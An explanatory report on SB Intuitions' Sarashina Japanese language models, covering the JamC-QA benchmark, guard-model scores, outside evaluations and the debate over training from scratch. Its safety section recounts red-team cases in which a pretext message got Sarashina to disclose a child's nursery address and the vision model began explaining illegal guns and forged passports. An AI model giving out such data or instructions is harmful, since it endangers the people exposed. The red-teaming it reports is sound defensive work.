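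岡 and colleagues wanted questions that a model could hardly answer without having learned about Japan. One is what the date 7 January 1989 is in the Japanese calendar, which counts years by the emperor's reign. The answer is the 64th year of Shōwa, because the next era, Heisei, began the following day. Another is where people read 神戸 as "Kanbe" instead of the usual "Kobe".

Eleven people wrote the questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. They could use Wikipedia and similar sites to check facts but not to find questions, because that would have favoured any model trained on the same pages. They had written 1,596 questions by December 2024.

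The researchers then tried the questions on eight weaker models and removed any that at least four of them answered correctly. One of those removed asked which prefecture hosts the Sendai Tanabata Festival, which is easy for anyone who knows where Sendai is. This left 1,045 questions in seven categories. The table shows the overall scores and two of the categories, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Overall | Local knowledge | Law |
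|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B | Japanese, upcycled from the 70B | 68.8 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Sarashina2-70B | Japanese, from scratch | 68.1 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B | Foreign, with further Japanese training | 61.1 | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | Multilingual | 57.1 | 50.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Multilingual | 55.5 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multilingual | 54.4 | 45.9 | 64.4 |
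| llm-jp-3-172B (beta) | Japanese, from scratch | 49.1 | 45.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Multilingual | 42.8 | 36.5 | 53.0 |

JamC-QA separates models that score about the same on JCommonsenseQA. Meta's two Llama models are nearly level on the older test but almost 13 points apart on JamC-QA. Sarashina2-70B leads Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, by nearly 14 points. However, training from scratch in Japan does not guarantee a good score. The beta version of llm-jp-3 was trained that way and came second to last.

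Swallow, a Llama model with further Japanese training, beat Sarashina on law. 岡 and colleagues attributed this partly to questions that weren't specific to Japan but had passed the filter, such as what people can send by international mail. But the pattern for law persisted in the larger, 2,309-question version of the test. The same three researchers report in an English paper, *JamC-QA* (Oka, Shibata and Yoshida, 2026), that models with further Japanese training do especially well on law and administration, while those trained from scratch are strong on local and cultural knowledge.

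The 70B and 8x70B Sarashina models both score 72.5 per cent on the larger version of JamC-QA, against 69.7 for a newer Swallow model, according to SB Intuitions' *Dataset Card for JamC-QA*. The English version of the card gives more decimal places, which show the 8x70B only two questions ahead of the 70B.

Sarashina2-70B leads Swallow overall because of two of the eight categories, local knowledge and geography, where it answers about 87 more questions correctly. Swallow answers about 24 more correctly on the remaining 1,640 questions. Local knowledge and geography might matter to a local tourist office, but an insurance company would have more use for law, where Swallow leads by almost 12 points.

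### Is it fair for a developer to write its own test?

SB Intuitions trained its models on a large amount of Japanese text and then wrote a test of what models can learn from such text. This choice of subject favours its models even if every question is fair. Five of the eight models used to filter out easy questions were foreign, which could have added to the advantage because questions that were easy for foreign models were more likely to be removed.

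The researchers also scored the models on the full set to check the effect of the filter. The scores were higher, but the ranking was the same. The researchers also used one of the company's own small models in the filter, which would tend to remove questions that suit Sarashina. These two points largely answer the objection about the filter, but not the one about the choice of subject.

岡 and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that a translated test carries over the culture of the country where it was written. Researchers in China and Korea had already written their own tests for this reason. 岡 and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saito, Mizuki and colleagues for the view that knowledge of Japan is a main reason to build Japanese models. The same group's *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compared 35 Japanese and multilingual models.

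This is a good argument for having a test like JamC-QA. SB Intuitions has made the test easy for others to run by publishing the questions with a ready-made command for its evaluation software. In the company's sample run, its own Sarashina2.2-0.5B scores 23.7 per cent, slightly below what guessing would achieve. The test doesn't measure writing, reasoning or following instructions, so it can't show that Sarashina is the best model for Japanese in general.

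### Detecting harmful text

SB Intuitions also tests whether its models can recognise harmful text. Sarashina Guard, a separate model based on Sarashina, checks both the user's messages and the main model's replies. Wataoka explains in slides for the communications ministry that it also identifies the type of harm, so that an operator can warn the user, block the reply or ask the main model for a new one.

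*Responsible AI Team* (Wataoka, 2025), a talk about the company's safety work, compares Sarashina Guard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 in 12 categories, including violence, personal information and excessive dependence on AI. It uses F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model catches.

More detailed figures came in March 2026, for a research model called Sarashina-wildguardjp-7B. Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, in *WildGuardTestJP*, translated an English safety test into Japanese and used it to compare guard models (F1 scores):

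| Guard model | User requests | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina-wildguardjp-7B | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama3-wildguardjp-8B | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| WildGuard | 77.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |

The company's model does much better than Llama Guard 3 and about as well as the best multilingual guards. Its Sarashina base doesn't seem to be the reason, because a Llama 3 model given the same kind of training, on Japanese translations of WildGuard's training data, did just as well. Both models also had an advantage over Llama Guard 3, because their training data and the test came from the same English project and so used the same definition of harmful content.

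Small differences in the table mean little. When seven people labelled 200 of the translated examples, they agreed with the original English labels on whether a request was harmful only 79.5 per cent of the time. The company's model did worse on requests written to trick it, scoring 83.5 against 92.3 on ordinary ones.

Without special training, the instruction-tuned version of Sarashina2.2-3B recognised harmful text poorly, scoring 59.4 on requests and 15.5 on replies, compared with 73.7 and 43.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. These scores don't measure how safely the model itself behaves. SB Intuitions warns on the model card that the instruction-tuned models have had only "limited safety training" and asks developers to add more before using them.

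### Testing how the models behave

More than 20 people attack the company's models every day to find weaknesses, according to Wataoka. They work from lists of over 500 risks and 30 styles of attack. In one successful attack, the attacker wrote a message full of typing errors, claiming to be an actor who had lost her phone and needed the address of her daughter's nursery school. Sarashina supplied a name, address and phone number. The team wrote a refusal to replace this reply and added the refusal to the training data.

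Wataoka also showed that Sarashina2-Vision-14B, the larger of the two image models, began to explain how to make illegal guns and forged passports when given pictures related to them. At the time, the team was revising the model's training data to replace such replies with safe ones.

In the slides for the ministry, Wataoka describes the six safety benchmarks that SB Intuitions uses but gives no scores for Sarashina. One benchmark tests whether a model refuses borderline but harmless requests, which too much safety training can cause. 黒澤, 高山 and colleagues developed this Japanese test in *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト* and tried it on eight models. Other benchmarks test for social bias and moral judgement, with questions such as whether it is wrong to send a telegram of congratulations after a death.

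SB Intuitions began joint safety research on 18 February 2026 with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research body. The company is to build and train the models, while NICT supplies language data and develops basic methods for detecting and suppressing harmful output. The research also aims to find new ways to measure safety (NICT, 2026). The announcement came eight days after the work began and contains no results.

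## How have outside researchers, users and the press judged them?

Independent tests cover most of the Sarashina2 and Sarashina2.2 models, but there appear to be none of the largest model, Sarashina2-8x70B, or of Sarashina3. Outsiders generally confirm that the models are strong on knowledge of Japan for their size, but give less support to broader claims.

### A test with typing errors

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested how well eleven models handle typing mistakes in Japanese. Most people type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor (IME) converts into Japanese script, so one slip can ruin a whole word. For example, someone who means to type *sanka* (参加, "participation") but enters *sanak* may get 三亜k, which means nothing.

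The two researchers, from Kobe University and the University of Hyogo, drew 128 questions at random from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. They showed the models five solved examples and asked for a single-letter answer. The table gives results, in per cent, for seven of the models, all instruction-tuned, on the unaltered questions.

| Model | JamC-QA (Japan) | JCommonsenseQA (common sense) | JMMLU (academic subjects) | Average |
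|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 57.8 | 94.5 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B (SFT) | 53.1 | 96.1 | 85.9 | 78.4 |
| llm-jp-3-13B | 50.8 | 89.8 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B | 46.1 | 93.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Sarashina2.2-1B | 31.3 | 67.2 | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.7 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| Sarashina2.2-0.5B | 27.3 | 46.9 | 31.3 | 35.2 |

Sarashina2.2-3B came first on JamC-QA, SB Intuitions' own test. It tied with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on common sense but trailed it by 31 points on academic subjects. Its average ranked fourth among the eleven models, ahead of several with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The two smaller Sarashina models had the lowest averages.

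Each test had only 128 questions, so small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better. On JamC-QA, Sarashina2.2-3B answered six more questions correctly than the GPT-OSS model that the Swallow Project had trained further on Japanese, and nine more than llm-jp-3-13B. Chance could explain either lead, but it could hardly explain the lead of 36 questions over the original GPT-OSS-20B, which did little better than guessing.

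GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, about as many as Sarashina2.2-3B has in total. But it reasons at length before answering, so Mibayashi and Ohshima allowed it up to 1,024 tokens per question, compared with 64 for Sarashina. Sarashina therefore needed far less computation per answer, as well as less memory.

The common-sense scores may not be comparable with those from other tests. Mibayashi and Ohshima describe all three benchmarks as having four choices, although JCommonsenseQA normally has five.

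The researchers then added errors to the questions but left the answer choices alone. They altered a tenth of the eligible characters or words, and at least one in every question. Sarashina2.2-3B scored as follows, in per cent:

| Error | JamC-QA | JCommonsenseQA | JMMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 94.5 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| Two keys swapped | 53.1 | 82.8 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| Wrong key pressed | 51.6 | 85.9 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
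| Wrong word with the same sound | 57.8 | 94.5 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| English typed in Japanese mode | 58.6 | 94.5 | 55.5 | 69.5 |
| Full-width letters and digits | 58.6 | 94.5 | 57.0 | 70.1 |

Only swapped and wrong keys lowered scores by much. Sarashina2.2-3B lost 7.8 points to swapped keys, the most of any model in the study, compared with an average of 4.7. It lost 6.0 points to wrong keys, slightly less than the average of 6.7. It still scored higher than the other ten models on JamC-QA under every kind of error.

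Scores fell most on the common-sense test, probably because its questions are short and one garbled word can obscure what is being asked. The tiny gains in the last two rows are noise, since 0.8 points on JamC-QA is a single question. A company that uses the model for customer chat might see smaller losses, depending on how many customer messages contain such errors.

### What does Japanese text teach a model?

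Saito and colleagues tested 35 base models, including Sarashina2-7B and Sarashina2-13B, on 19 tasks in Japanese and English, and looked for patterns in the scores. If the models that do well at a task in English also do well at it in Japanese, training on Japanese text is probably not the reason.

Scores on the Japanese and English versions of the tests had a correlation of 0.98 for programming, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.91 for academic subjects, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Japanese tests are translations of the English ones, which makes a close match more likely. A test of academic subjects written in Japan might match less well.

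Saito and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which reduces many scores to a few underlying factors, to the models' results. The first factor, a kind of general ability, accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between models. The second accounted for 15 per cent and mainly reflected how well models answered questions about Japan and translated English into Japanese. This second factor rose with the amount of computing a developer had devoted to Japanese text (a correlation of 0.78) but was only weakly related to the amount devoted to English (0.16).

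The Sarashina2 models scored high on this second factor, which fits their large amount of Japanese training. Saito and colleagues measure the computing used to train a model in a language by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens in that language. They estimate that Sarashina2 was trained on 1.05 trillion Japanese tokens, against about 0.1 trillion for the Swallow models built on Llama 2. By this measure, Sarashina2-13B received almost twice as much Japanese training as Swallow 70B, and more than any other model for which they had an estimate.

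The study also found that the five Japanese models trained from scratch, two of them Sarashina2 models, scored consistently lower as a group than foreign models with further Japanese training. They were weakest at arithmetic and programming, and SB Intuitions later published similarly low scores for Sarashina2-7B on both.

This finding seems to contradict SB Intuitions (2024), which reported that Sarashina2 beat adapted foreign models of similar size. Both findings can be true because the comparisons differed. The company's average left out arithmetic and programming, while Saito and colleagues compared whole groups of models. Their adapted group included four 70B models, but their from-scratch group had none larger than 13B. They suggest small size and limited training budgets as reasons for the from-scratch models' lower scores.

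Several of the researchers also help develop Swallow, a family of adapted foreign models, so they have a stake in the outcome. They have published every model's scores, so others can check the comparison.

### A competitor's leaderboard

The Swallow Project, run by two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo with a national research institute, also tests other developers' models. Praise from the project is some evidence of Sarashina's quality, because the project gains nothing by giving it.

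Sarashina's best result is in the Swallow Project's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025). Among base models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, Sarashina2.2-3B had the highest average on ten Japanese tasks, 51.6 out of 100. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.1, and the project's own new 2B model scored 42.1. The half-point gap between the top two is negligible, but Sarashina2.2-3B is the smaller model and came out seven weeks before Qwen3.

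The 70B model did less well. The Swallow Project's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) describes Sarashina2-70B as "a high-performing domestic model developed from scratch" and compares it with several others on the same kind of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest with 64.6, followed by the new Swallow model with 62.9 and Qwen2.5-72B with 62.3, so Sarashina2-70B came fourth at best. The Swallow model, which was adapted from a foreign one, also scored highest on NIILC, a test of encyclopedic facts, where Sarashina might have been expected to lead. On JamC-QA, SB Intuitions' own test, Sarashina2-70B has stayed ahead of the Swallow models it was compared with.

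The project left Sarashina2-70B out of its chat test because SB Intuitions had never released an instruction-tuned version. Ordinary users have probably taken less notice of the model for the same reason.

As of May 2026, the Swallow Project's leaderboard listed six Sarashina base models and the instruction-tuned 3B, but not Sarashina2-8x70B. The project gives no reason for the omission, though the model needs 16 high-end processors.

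In October 2025 the project added SB Intuitions' JamC-QA to its tests for instruction-tuned models and dropped JEMHopQA, an older test of factual knowledge. The project competes with SB Intuitions but evidently finds JamC-QA useful, which partly answers the worry that the company wrote the test to suit its own models.

The leaderboard also shows how strong foreign models had become in Japanese. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 89.1 on five Japanese tasks, including one that tests knowledge of Japan, according to the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*. The strongest open-weight model, a Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, averaged 82.3. The top models did about as well at mathematics and science in Japanese as in English, which is consistent with Saito and colleagues' findings.

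Knowledge of Japan was a partial exception. On JEMHopQA, the Japanese-adapted Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B scored 65.8, slightly above the 63.5 of GPT-OSS-120B, which is a much stronger model overall. A model specialized in Japanese can outscore a general model like GPT-OSS-120B on facts about Japan, but outscoring the largest commercial models is harder.

### Who downloads the models?

In April 2026, Hugging Face listed 6 downloads in the previous month for Sarashina2-8x70B, 41 for Sarashina2-70B and 794 for Sarashina2-7B. The figure for the instruction-tuned Sarashina2.2-3B was 17,300 in April 2025, a month after its release.

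Age explains some of that difference, because the older models had been out for well over a year and the 3B was new. But the 8x70B had never been popular. A copy of its model card from March 2025 or earlier shows 43 downloads in a month. Its size and non-commercial licence would explain much of this, regardless of its quality.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. One person may download a model many times, and an automated system may fetch it every time it starts, while a company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. Customers of SoftBank's paid services don't appear in the figures.

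Official download counts miss some of the interest in the models because copies published by other people are counted separately, though those counts are small. One user converted Sarashina2-70B into a compressed format for home computers, and Hugging Face showed 140 monthly downloads for that version in late 2024, more than three times the official model's figure in April 2026. On Ollama, another site, *sbintuitions-sarashina2.2-3b-instruct-v0.1* had 336 downloads in total by December 2025.

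The clearest sign of interest in the 8x70B is a discussion on its Hugging Face page from around November 2024. A user called cpumaxx asked about support for llama.cpp, a free program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers, and the thread drew ten replies. Sho Takase, one of the SB Intuitions researchers who studied upcycling, took part, according to his own Hugging Face page. Compression would have made the model easier to run, but even at a quarter of its original size it would take up more than 200 gigabytes.

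Other developers have built on the models, mainly the smaller ones. miurror's *flicklog-sarashina-gguf* adapts the instruction-tuned Sarashina2.2-0.5B for an app called FlickLog. The developer trained it on 5,000 selected examples to suggest tags and write quick replies, then compressed it to run on the user's device. The model scores barely above guessing on tests of knowledge, but this is a sensible use for it because the app needs short, fluent Japanese and the MIT licence allows commercial use.

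Sarashina2-8x70B also comes first among general-purpose models built from scratch in a catalogue of Japanese models by LLM-jp, the research consortium behind the llm-jp models. The order probably reflects size rather than quality, since the next entry, LLM-jp-3 172B, is smaller.

### Government and press

The Digital Agency's G-Biz Portal project is an example of official use, but it is weak evidence of how the government rates the model. SoftBank used its own subsidiary's model, so the agency may have been satisfied with the results without comparing Sarashina with another model.

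The Japanese trade press has mostly repeated the companies' announcements. クラウド Watch and ITmedia reported what is on sale, and ITmedia took its comparison of token counts from the company. Evidence of how well the models work comes instead from researchers such as Mibayashi and Ohshima.

### Train from scratch or adapt a foreign model?

The main dispute about Sarashina is whether a Japanese company should train its own models at all. Tamba, SB Intuitions' former president, argues that it should. Many developers use a foreign model as a "teacher", for example to write training examples for their own model. Tamba warns that they could suddenly lose access to it. A company that can train a model from scratch could still make the next one.

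Foreign models also come with conditions. The Swallow Project built one of its model families on Google's Gemma 2 and used a Llama model to write some of the training data. As a result, the models are subject to both Google's terms and Meta's licence, and their names begin with "Gemma-2-Llama". SB Intuitions sets similar conditions for anyone who builds on its non-commercial models.

Saito and colleagues, who themselves adapt foreign models, mention the security risks of relying on a few foreign companies as one reason developers build local models.

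The argument about access is strongest for models that customers can use only over the internet, because the supplier can shut down the service. A supplier can't remove a model that someone has already downloaded, so a Japanese developer could keep adapting an old open-weight model for years, although the model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

SB Intuitions isn't fully independent either. It has trained its models on American processors, SoftBank's "sovereign" cloud uses Oracle technology, and the company hasn't said which model generated the synthetic data for Sarashina2.2.

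The first argument for adapting an existing model is that it takes much less training than building one from scratch. Meta had already trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. By Saito and colleagues' figures, the Swallow developers added only about 100 billion more, a twentieth of what SB Intuitions used to train its own 70B model. The model they started from already had most of the general skills that Japanese text does little to improve.

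The extra training can add a lot of local knowledge. It raised Llama 3.3's score on NIILC from 57.0 to 73.2. In Mibayashi and Ohshima's test, one Swallow version of GPT-OSS-20B scored 23 points higher than the original on JamC-QA and lost only two points on academic subjects. The Swallow Project (2026) reports smaller gains on JamC-QA, of 3.6 and 3.9 points, for two Qwen3 models. The training also lowered Llama 3.3's score on a Japanese programming test by 14 points, even after the developers had improved the training data to limit the loss.

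Sakana AI, which developed TinySwallow, has also chosen adaptation. It built its Namazu Small model on one from Nvidia.

For larger models, test results support adapting an existing model over training one from scratch. Sarashina2-70B trailed an adapted Llama of the same size on the Swallow Project's general tests, and SB Intuitions has not released a larger ordinary model since. The case for training from scratch is stronger for small models, because Sarashina2.2-3B matched the best foreign base model of its size class in Japanese and outscored a group of mostly larger models on knowledge of Japan.

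A buyer who only wants good answers has little reason to care how the developer trained the model. But a ministry or bank that must be able to replace its model if a foreign supplier withdraws may accept a somewhat lower score.
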